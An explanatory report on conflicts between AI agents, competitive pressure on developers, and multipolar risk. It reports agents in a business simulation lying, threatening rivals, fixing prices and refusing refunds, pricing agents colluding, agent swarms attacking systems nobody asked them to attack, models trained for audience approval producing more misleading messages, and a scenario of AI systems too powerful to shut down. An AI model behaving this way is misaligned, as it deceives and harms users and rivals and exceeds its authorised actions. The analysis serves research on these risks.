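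This fits the idea that agents coordinate better with their own copies, although these agents shared a world rather than a budget and weren't serving rival users. Skill at ordinary tasks also poorly predicted coordination in same-model teams. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the possible reward for ordinary tasks and 4.2% for joint tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%.

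### Remedies that worked, and for which failures

The team's failures with the shared budget suggest that no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. Paliskara and colleagues therefore added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size. With a lead instructed to rank jobs strictly by value per token, teams of four and eight even did better than the coordinator.

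The last comparison is slightly biased toward the team lead, because some of its advantage may come from clearer instructions. The lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

The study's other three sets of scenarios involved different resources. In one, four programmers' agents tried to get corrections into a software release before a deadline. In another, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the third, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. These are the results for Opus 5:

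| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | Team with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Group order or booking | 88% | 44% | 58% |

The rows measure different things: the value of the corrections released, the share of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing out, and how often the final order respected the request.

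For the software release, the most successful remedy was to tell everyone the release manager's priorities and have a lead announce at the start which correction to drop. Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the priorities but had no lead.

In the clinic, better communication would not have been enough. When the relevant facts were spread over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book for a same-day visit. The agents had often booked these patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. The remedy was a set of instructions, including one not to offer an urgent patient any alternative to a same-day visit. Opus 5 teams that couldn't send messages did better than teams that could, by 81.0% to 69.5%, though the teams without messaging could still read shared patient notes.

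The failures with group orders came partly from the messaging system. An agent received messages only at the start of its next turn, so it could place the order before seeing what another agent had sent. In at least 94% of the team episodes that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed it, but the request arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of these episodes, depending on the model.

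Written house rules against changing other people's choices or ordering too early helped somewhat, as the table shows, but 73% of Opus 5 episodes still included a change that went against the request. A technical check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers reran failed episodes with this check, Opus 5 respected the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% when they reran the same episodes without it.

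The message delay is another cause of failure, separate from the models' training and the users' goals. An engineer could fix it without retraining a model or changing what anyone asked for, but only if someone controls the platform. Similarly, having a team lead requires the users to accept one. Neither condition is certain when people's agents meet on a public service.

### Control programs from different suppliers in mobile networks

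Mobile phone companies have dealt with a version of this problem for longer, and their programs do come from different suppliers. Open RAN lets a phone company run control programs from many suppliers on the same radio access network (RAN), the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts. Some of these programs, called xApps, adjust the network as often as every hundredth of a second. Many are fixed rules or small trained models rather than language models.

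Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks*, trace the problem back to 4G networks, whose automatic functions could already undo each other's changes. They cite industry analysts who count more than 50 suppliers of such programs for Open RAN. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the standards, divides conflicts between the programs into three types. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, give an example of each:

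- **Direct conflict** occurs when two programs change the same setting. One program tries to keep calls connected as people move, and another tries to improve coverage. Both control a mast's transmission power and may ask for different levels.
- **Indirect conflict** occurs when a program changes a setting that another doesn't control but that affects the other's results. The coverage program tilts an antenna, and more calls drop, which is what the first program was trying to prevent.
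- **Implicit conflict** comes from a link that isn't obvious from the settings and measurements each program uses. A load-balancing program moves phones from a crowded mast to its neighbours. Meanwhile, an energy-saving program turns down the neighbours' power. The phones that moved now get a weak signal.

Direct conflicts are the easiest to find because the network can list which programs change each setting. Implicit conflicts may appear only once the programs run together. In their survey, Wadud, Sinha and colleagues found that researchers lack labelled examples of conflicts and rarely run end-to-end tests of methods for handling implicit ones.

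Programs that are harmless on their own can do damage when their goals conflict. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz cite a test in which one program tried to increase throughput (the amount of data the network delivers) and another tried to save energy. The programs kept reversing each other's changes, and throughput fell by half.

For programs like these, the reward and the assigned task are nearly the same, so it makes little sense to ask whether training or the task caused the conflict. A supplier designs or trains an energy-saving program to save energy, and the phone company installs it to do that. With a general-purpose model such as Claude, the reward and the task differ because the developer chooses the rewards long before a user chooses the task.

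### Testing whether two goals can both be met

A common way to handle a direct conflict is to give one program priority and ignore the other's requests. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN* that this is often unnecessary, because when two programs control the same setting, the result may still meet both programs' objectives.

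They describe each program by a target *r* and a tolerance *d*. The program does nothing while its measurement stays between *r* − *d* and *r* + *d*, and acts only when it leaves that range. Two programs that watch the same measurement are compatible if their ranges overlap, which happens when

|*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂

Suppose the throughput program targets 33 megabits per second, the energy-saving program targets 23, and each has a tolerance of 10. The first accepts speeds from 23 to 43 and the second from 13 to 33. Between 23 and 33, neither needs to make a change, so the network can let both control the setting. If their targets were 25 apart, the ranges would not overlap, and one program would have to accept a speed outside its range.

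In a larger group, some value suits every program if each pair of programs has overlapping ranges, so checking twenty programs takes only 190 pairwise comparisons. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit belong to at most two programs. Because those programs' ranges overlap, the first limit is no higher than the second, and every value between them suits the whole group. With several measurements, the same check applies to each one separately.

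Zolghadr and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation of one mast, where both programs controlled how much radio capacity the network could use. They let compatible programs share control and otherwise gave the energy-saving program priority. With tolerances of 10, they measured how far throughput fell outside the programs' acceptable ranges on average:

| Gap between the targets | Situation | Average miss |
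|---|---|---|
| Up to 17 | The ranges overlap | Below 0.2% |
| Between 18 and 20 | They overlap, but no available setting reaches the overlap | Up to about 5.8% |
| 25 | They don't overlap, so one program has priority | About 26% |

The middle row shows a limit of the test. The simulated network offered only six levels of capacity, and none of them produced a throughput in the narrow range that both programs accepted. Too little demand can cause the same problem. In another simulation, the programs needed at least 37 megabits per second, but 30 phones used only 30 in total, so no setting could satisfy both programs. With 50 phones, the average miss was about 0.2% when the programs shared control and 4% when one always had priority.

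The method assumes that each program has a known acceptable range, and the experiments covered only direct conflicts between two programs. The method would be harder to apply to language-model agents, whose users rarely say exactly what they would accept. Still, Rosa's message that Friday would be fine is this kind of information, and an agent that passed it on would let the others find a plan that suits everyone.

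*Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a category called objective incompatibility, for goals that can't be met together whichever programs the network uses. Sometimes the stated targets obviously contradict each other. When they don't, a language model in the system tries one combination of programs, diagnoses what went wrong and tries another. If the same requests keep failing, that is evidence that the goals are incompatible.

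The same reasoning applies when a company swaps models to find the cause of a conflict between AI agents. If several models fail in the same way, the tasks are more likely the cause, though the models may share a weakness. In Anthropic's experiment, no model could have written one program entirely in three languages at once, but choosing a better model could prevent most of the damage.

### What has happened outside experiments

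There are few public examples of deployed agents fighting over a shared resource. Anthropic says behaviour it saw in real use inspired its experiment with incompatible goals, but it doesn't describe that behaviour or say how often it occurred.

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, in which its research strategist Will Anderson reviews three prominent incidents. In two of them, agents cooperated when they were supposed to work independently, and in the third, a hacking group divided an attack between copies of Claude. None of the three was mainly a conflict between agents with rival tasks. The incidents mostly involved agents from a single developer, so they provide little evidence about how agents from rival companies treat each other.

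This doesn't show that such conflicts are rare. A cancelled job or a spoiled group order would seldom make the news, and the people affected might not know that another agent was responsible. Opportunities for conflict are also increasing. Paliskara and colleagues point out that the delivery company DoorDash already lets several people's agents add to one group order.

Anderson expects that how developers train agents to work together will affect which problems appear. Training that rewards an agent for following a group could make it too willing to abandon its own task. If developers reward each agent for its share of a joint result, agents might claim credit for others' work or hide their own methods. Competitive training could make agents more likely to exploit or threaten each other.

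Some evidence supports the last of these predictions. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest between agents, some Claude models lied, threatened rivals, fixed prices and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Opus 4.8 may have differed from earlier models in other ways, but this is unusually direct evidence that a developer's training choices can change how an agent treats its rivals. Developers face a trade-off, however, because an agent without that training may be easier for other agents to cheat.

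## How competition between developers shapes what models pursue

Competition for customers, staff and investment can change what a model pursues, because it pushes developers to reward behavior that attracts customers, whether or not it benefits those customers. It can also cut the time a developer spends checking a model, so that more faults reach the public. Either problem can occur without the other. A company with no deadline might train a chatbot to flatter people because flattery sells. A company in a hurry might miss a dangerous flaw even if it chose a sensible reward.

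### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what models learn when training rewards them for beating a competitor. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

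For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different life stories, each of whom commented on both versions and picked one. The simpler training method fine-tuned the model on the version that most of the 20 preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the comments. Neither method rewarded or punished claims for being false.

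The trained models then competed against their untrained selves on 1,024 new items per task, while GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Audience choices won (50% is a tie) | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
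| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements also became more common, as did social media posts that encouraged harmful behaviour. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more of the audience while spreading less disinformation.

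El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. This overstates how much deception accompanied the gain in sales, because the two figures come from different training methods. With the simpler method, Llama's sales rose by 6.3 percentage points and misrepresentation by 5.7%. With text feedback, its sales rose by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024 products. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence of a problem, because the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49.

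It's also doubtful that false claims won many of the sales. After training, 2.6% of Llama's pitches were misleading. Even if all of them had won, they would have added only about 1.3 points to an even split, so most of the 5.9-point gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered accurate. Under the simpler method, the share of Qwen's pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its sales hardly changed.

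A better explanation for the sales results might be that the training reward didn't depend on whether the pitches were true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers this situation, where a reward omits something people care about and optimisation reduces it. But the main results compare the trained models only with models that hadn't had this training, so extra training on a model's own writing could have caused some of the change, whatever the audience preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate that effect from the effect of the audience's preferences.

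### How far a simulated audience resembles a market

To check one of their results with real people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the share that the simulated customers had given it. GPT-4o mini therefore seems to be a fair stand-in for people comparing two sales pitches. The check didn't cover voters or social media users, and it measured what people said they would buy rather than what they bought.

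The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so unlike real customers, they couldn't check a claim, return a product or warn others in a review. Suppose a false claim about a kettle brings a retailer 60 extra sales at a profit of £10 each. If 30 of those customers return the kettle and each return costs the retailer £25, it loses £150 overall. American law also prohibits deceptive sales practices, but a penalty deters a company only if somebody is likely to notice the deception.

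The simulation may be more realistic for politics and news, where readers rarely check claims and don't receive a product that could disappoint them. As El and Zou point out, the public bears most of the harm from disinformation, while the organisation that spreads it keeps the audience. Companies can also train larger models on far more feedback than this experiment used. ChatGPT users' ratings contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update in a similar way.

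Competition rewards what customers can observe, so it doesn't always favour deception. It can serve customers well when they can judge the result, for instance by running the code that a model wrote.

### A race in which safety costs speed

A company under competitive pressure may also check its models less. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI.

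Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a small cut in safety can decide the race.

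Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety, *s*. If there are two teams, neither knows its own capability or the other's, and μ = 1 and *e* = 1, then both choose the same *s* and each wins half the time.

If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains it 0.01 × *s*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra 0.01 chance of disaster, which costs it 0.005. Cutting pays as long as *s* is above 0.5. Both teams end up at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%, even though each would have preferred a race in which both were careful. The general solution is

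*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

Halving the enmity halves the benefit of winning, so the two teams choose full safety. Making capability more important also helps, and at μ = 2 the two hostile teams would choose full safety. With five teams at full enmity, *s* falls to 0.2, because each team was unlikely to win anyway and so has less to lose by taking a risk.

The formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 1:

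| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when they need to take risks. Suppose everyone knows that the leader has a capability of 0.8 and its rival 0.5. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − 0.3. Winning this way is worth at most *s* − 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between them, so the rival has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than 0.3 / *e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader therefore chooses a safety level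 of 0.3, which carries a 70% chance of disaster. At half the enmity, it can choose 0.6.

In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. The lead between two random teams averages one third, which gives the 67% in the table.

When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the most risk. Adding teams can then make the race safer if capability matters enough, because a weak team becomes less likely to win.

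In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's companies publish test results and use each other's models, so the last column is probably closer to their position.

### Objections to the race model

Nobody has measured enmity or μ for real companies, so the percentages aren't forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also list simplifying assumptions in their model: every team feels the same enmity towards every other, information is either exact or absent, and teams go straight to the equilibrium.

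A more basic objection is to the assumption that safety always slows teams down. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one contributor argued that systems need at least some kinds of safety to work in the real world. An agent that deletes its user's files, for example, is both unsafe and hard to sell. The objection is strongest for faults that appear early and annoy customers, and weaker for a model that behaves properly until it has an unusual opportunity to do harm.

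In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top" in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts staff and customers, so its rivals copy the practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon become more interested in that practice.

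Staff and customers can reward only the safety they can see. The race model can represent this reward as a smaller loss of speed for each unit of safety. If each unit reduced speed by only half a unit, the two hostile teams who don't know their capabilities would choose full safety, just as they do when enmity halves.

Amodei accepts that a leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but also that its lead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic's example leads other companies both to race towards superintelligence and to copy safety standards that are still far too low. They disagree largely about whether the best current practices would be good enough if everyone adopted them.

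The result about knowledge may also be a poor guide to policy. In the model, teams can't make agreements, so information only helps them judge how much risk to take. Companies that agreed to slow down would need information to check that the others were complying. Armstrong and colleagues recognise that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium and that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

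### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. A simple reading of the race model would rule out such a delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

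The delay is easier to reconcile with the version of the race model in which everyone knows who is ahead, because a leader can then use its lead to work on safety without losing. Karpf (2026) pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company asking for a slowdown was winning the race. If Anthropic's lead is about as long as the delay, the delay is consistent with the race model. A voluntary slowdown by a company that was behind would be harder to explain.

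OpenAI might be an example of a developer slowing down despite competition. According to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to work on safety, and that this had hurt its competitive position. But OpenAI may have had little choice, because it had just had a serious accident. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

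The delay may also have set Anthropic back very little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much it would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six-week delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic hasn't stopped its research, so it can keep improving its methods while the training run is on hold.

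Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for research into better capabilities. This could matter more than the six-week delay because it applies again with every new model. Lifland estimates that if the wait continued as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

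Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks, because they are measuring different things. A company can lose customers by releasing a product late, even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If the company makes its model harder to steal, the risk could fall by more than a three-day delay would suggest. Yicai reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety projects.

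Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected a heavy loss. But the company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, and its price may have moved for other reasons.

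The people who build these systems mostly describe the pressure in the same terms as the race model. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It also asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Amodei's plan follows similar reasoning. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators, but he wants companies and governments to coordinate limits on the pace of progress.

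The delay is therefore weak evidence against the race model. A better test could come in January. If a rival released a stronger AI model and Anthropic still extended its delay, it would be giving up a position that the race model predicts it would defend.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Competition can also set companies' deployed systems directly against each other. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for its user on Amazon. Amazon wants to keep the agent out. According to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026), the public dispute began in November 2025, and in March 2026 Amazon won a court order that stopped the Assistant from operating inside Amazon accounts.

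The legal argument depends on how the Assistant works, which Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the shopper's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. When the shopper asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

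Amazon argued that Perplexity was entering Amazon's computers without permission, in violation of federal and California computer crime laws. It said that an agent that can act is more than a browser that only displays a page, and Perplexity itself had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity likened the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address and payment details at checkout.

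On 4 August 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the order. It held that these laws apply to people and that the Assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The panel didn't decide which comparison was better. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's concern that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

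Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Assistant can therefore shop on Amazon for now, but the lawsuit isn't over, because the panel sent it back to the lower court.

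None of these arguments is about how anyone trained a model. The Assistant acts for a shopper, who may want only the £25 kettle, while Amazon's website acts for Amazon, which may prefer to show the £60 one first. Amazon would have the same complaint if Perplexity replaced the model behind the Assistant with another developer's, but it would have no complaint if it offered the identical agent to its own customers under its own instructions.

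Perplexity also has its own interests, and because its servers send the Assistant's instructions, it could in principle steer shoppers towards whatever suits it. Calling the Assistant a tool settles who is accessing Amazon's computers under these laws, but not whose interests the Assistant serves when the shopper and Perplexity want different things. Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, so the two companies could end the dispute by agreeing on terms, without retraining any models.

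## When a variety of models is safer than one, and when it is not

Shoppers can benefit from the rivalry between Amazon and Perplexity. Someone who suspects that Amazon's website favours the £60 kettle can ask the Assistant, and someone who distrusts the Assistant can ask a third company's model. If the systems have different biases, one may reveal what another left out.

Variety also limits how far a single mistake spreads. Suppose five employers screen applicants with the same model, which wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. All five employers would reject the same people. If they used five different models with the same error rate but independent mistakes, only one good candidate in 100,000 would be rejected by all five. Both benefits depend on the models going wrong in different ways, and having many systems also creates new risks.

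### How opposite biases can protect a user

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a version of the shopper's argument. In their model, a user has to choose an action and talks privately to several AI systems, which know facts that she doesn't. Each developer wants her to choose whatever suits the developer. The theorem doesn't require any of them to share her values. It requires only that some weighted average of their values comes close to hers:

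|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* − *u*| ≤ ε

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, *U*₁ is its value to the first developer, and so on. The weights *w* are nonnegative and add up to 1, and *c* is any constant. The gap must stay within ε for every action she could take and every way the facts could turn out. Under some further assumptions, she can then expect to do at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system.

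Suppose a customer would value the £25 kettle at 0.6 and the £60 one at 0.5 if she knew the facts. Three developers agree with her about the cheap kettle but have a bias about the expensive one. With *b* = 0.2, the values are:

| | £25 kettle | £60 kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Developer with bias +*b* | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Developer with bias −*b* | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Developer with bias +2*b* | 0.6 | 0.9 |

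The biases +*b* and −*b* average out exactly, so ε is 0 and the customer loses nothing. With biases +*b* and +2*b*, every weighted average of 0.7 and 0.9 is at least 0.7, so some bias always remains. The best choice puts all the weight on the first developer and uses the constant to split the remaining gap between the two kettles. That leaves ε at 0.1, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.2.

Biases of different sizes can also cancel. For example, +*b* and −2*b* cancel with weights of two thirds and one third. The customer doesn't need to know these weights or average anything, because competition between the developers protects her. If she is about to buy the £60 kettle, the developer with bias −*b* values that outcome at 0.3 and the other purchase at 0.6, so it gains by offering her a truthful model.

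The proof generalises this. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by switching to the model that a perfectly aligned developer would release. The current outcome therefore scores at least as high as the outcome after a switch on every developer's values, and on any weighted average of those values. One such average is within ε of the user's own values, so she is at most 2ε worse off than she would be after the switch, with an error of up to ε for each outcome. But with biases +*b* and +2*b*, both developers prefer to sell the £60 kettle and neither has a reason to correct the other. Adding a developer with bias +3*b* would not help.

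Collina and colleagues apply the idea to a doctor who consults models made by drug companies, each of which favours its maker's drug. If four companies' models each add 0.2 to the value of their maker's drug, averaging the models' estimates adds 0.05 to every drug and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if one company has no model, the average adds about 0.07 to each of the other three drugs and nothing to that company's drug, so the doctor might miss it even if it is slightly better.

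### Whether real models meet the conditions

The theorem assumes that the user knows how each model behaves and draws the right conclusions from its output. It also assumes that developers choose their models in response to each other and reach an equilibrium, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is hard to compute even in simpler games.

The basic version also requires that an aligned model could lead the user to her best action, or at least that it wouldn't matter which developer supplied such a model. Another version drops this requirement but assumes that the user tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best, as a company might when it signs with one supplier after a trial.

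A courtroom example shows why the developers have to respond to each other. A judge knows that two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, and their values add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor does best by calling everyone guilty, and the defence lawyer does best by admitting guilt for half of the guilty defendants and calling everyone else innocent. Half of the defendants the defence lawyer calls innocent are then guilty, which is just low enough for this judge to acquit them all. As a result, a third of all verdicts are wrong, despite the two opposed advisers.

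Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim at the user's values and miss at random. If the errors are independent and average zero, enough models will satisfy the condition. It is sufficient to have

*k* > ln(2*N* / δ) / (2ε²)

models, where *N* is the number of combinations of actions and facts, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With two kettles, two possible states of the facts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 254 models. Fewer might be enough in practice, but no customer has anything like 254 independent developers to choose from.

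Real developers' errors aren't independent either. The six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested all leaned left by default, and companies that train on thumbs-up ratings may all produce models that agree too readily. A conservative user, or someone who needs a blunt warning about a friend's restaurant, may therefore face biases in the same direction, more like +*b* and +2*b*.

The paper's experiments are only modestly reassuring. In the main ones, the researchers created 100 versions of GPT-4.1 mini by giving it differently worded instructions, then looked for the weighted combination closest to a target set of judgements. The combination's mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single version's on ethical questions and 71% to 75% lower on film ratings. This shows that a good combination can exist when no single system is close, but not that rival companies' errors cancel,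 since every version used the same underlying model.

The researchers also had to fit the weights to known judgements. A simple average did poorly, and on film ratings it did worse than the best single version. The theorem therefore doesn't support asking five chatbots and going with the typical answer. In a test of nine language models on opinion polls, the best weighted combination again matched real people's answers more closely than the best single model did.

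### When every agent makes the same choice

Using only one model can be worse than using a variety. Anthropic found in its August 2026 study that copies of one model often act alike where people would differ. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

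Unlike matching titles, matching demands on a shared system can do harm. Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests. Making more frequent requests is a sensible tactic for a single agent, but it fails when every agent does it.

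Similar agents can also collude. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without a direct channel, by reading a public list.

Sellers can collude without talking. In a made-up market, three sellers each buy a product for 10, sell it for 14 and split 90 customers equally, so each earns 120 a round. A seller who cuts its price to 13 gets every customer and earns 270 that round. If the others match the new price in the next round, all three earn 90 from then on. The price cut gains 150 once and loses 30 in every later round, so five more rounds wipe out the gain. A seller who expects rivals to react as it would therefore has good reason to keep its price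 at 14.

Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes. But it didn't test mixed groups, so the study identifies a problem with groups of similar agents without showing that variety would solve it. Different models could also copy prices from a public list. Mixing models might make collusion less stable, since the models Affonso tested often cooperated less with other models than with their own copies. It could also weaken useful cooperation for the same reason.

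An operator can also get some variety out of one model by organising the work differently. Anthropic used copies of Mythos Preview to search for security flaws in open-source software. Independent copies, each assigned to its own section of code, found 21 flaws. A group of 45 copies that shared a forum and chose where to look found 266, using about four times as much text. The two approaches had only 12 flaws in common, partly because the group searched beyond the sections that the independent copies covered.

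### Harm that no single system intends

Even if every model served its own user well, many models together might not serve people well. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that people are unlikely to stick to one system with one owner. Once somebody can delegate important work to a powerful system, others will want a share of control, its makers will want to sell copies, and rival groups will try to reproduce it. Most safety research at the time dealt with one person instructing one system, and they warn that this may leave the harder case of many people and many systems unsolved.

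In one example, no team builds anything dangerous by itself. One group deploys a powerful system that manages machine-learning projects but lacks some key ability. Another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The deployed system finds and uses the algorithm, and becomes too powerful for people to stop. Each group could have tested its own product carefully and missed this, because the danger came from the combination.

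Critch and Krueger don't predict that coordination will fail. Fourteen years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them. But competing trading programs contributed to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Critch and Krueger conclude that researchers should prepare for many owners with many AI systems before the need becomes urgent.

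Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes how such a failure could end in human extinction. One of the stories, the "Production Web", goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies build competing management tools from a newly published algorithm. Businesses that don't use them fall behind.
2. The most automated businesses trade mainly with each other, because they can make deals faster. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their staff.
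3. Goods become very cheap. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and lawyers struggle to prove harm while customers are doing so well.
4. Company boards can no longer tell whether the businesses serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the businesses too much to shut them down.
5. Production gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

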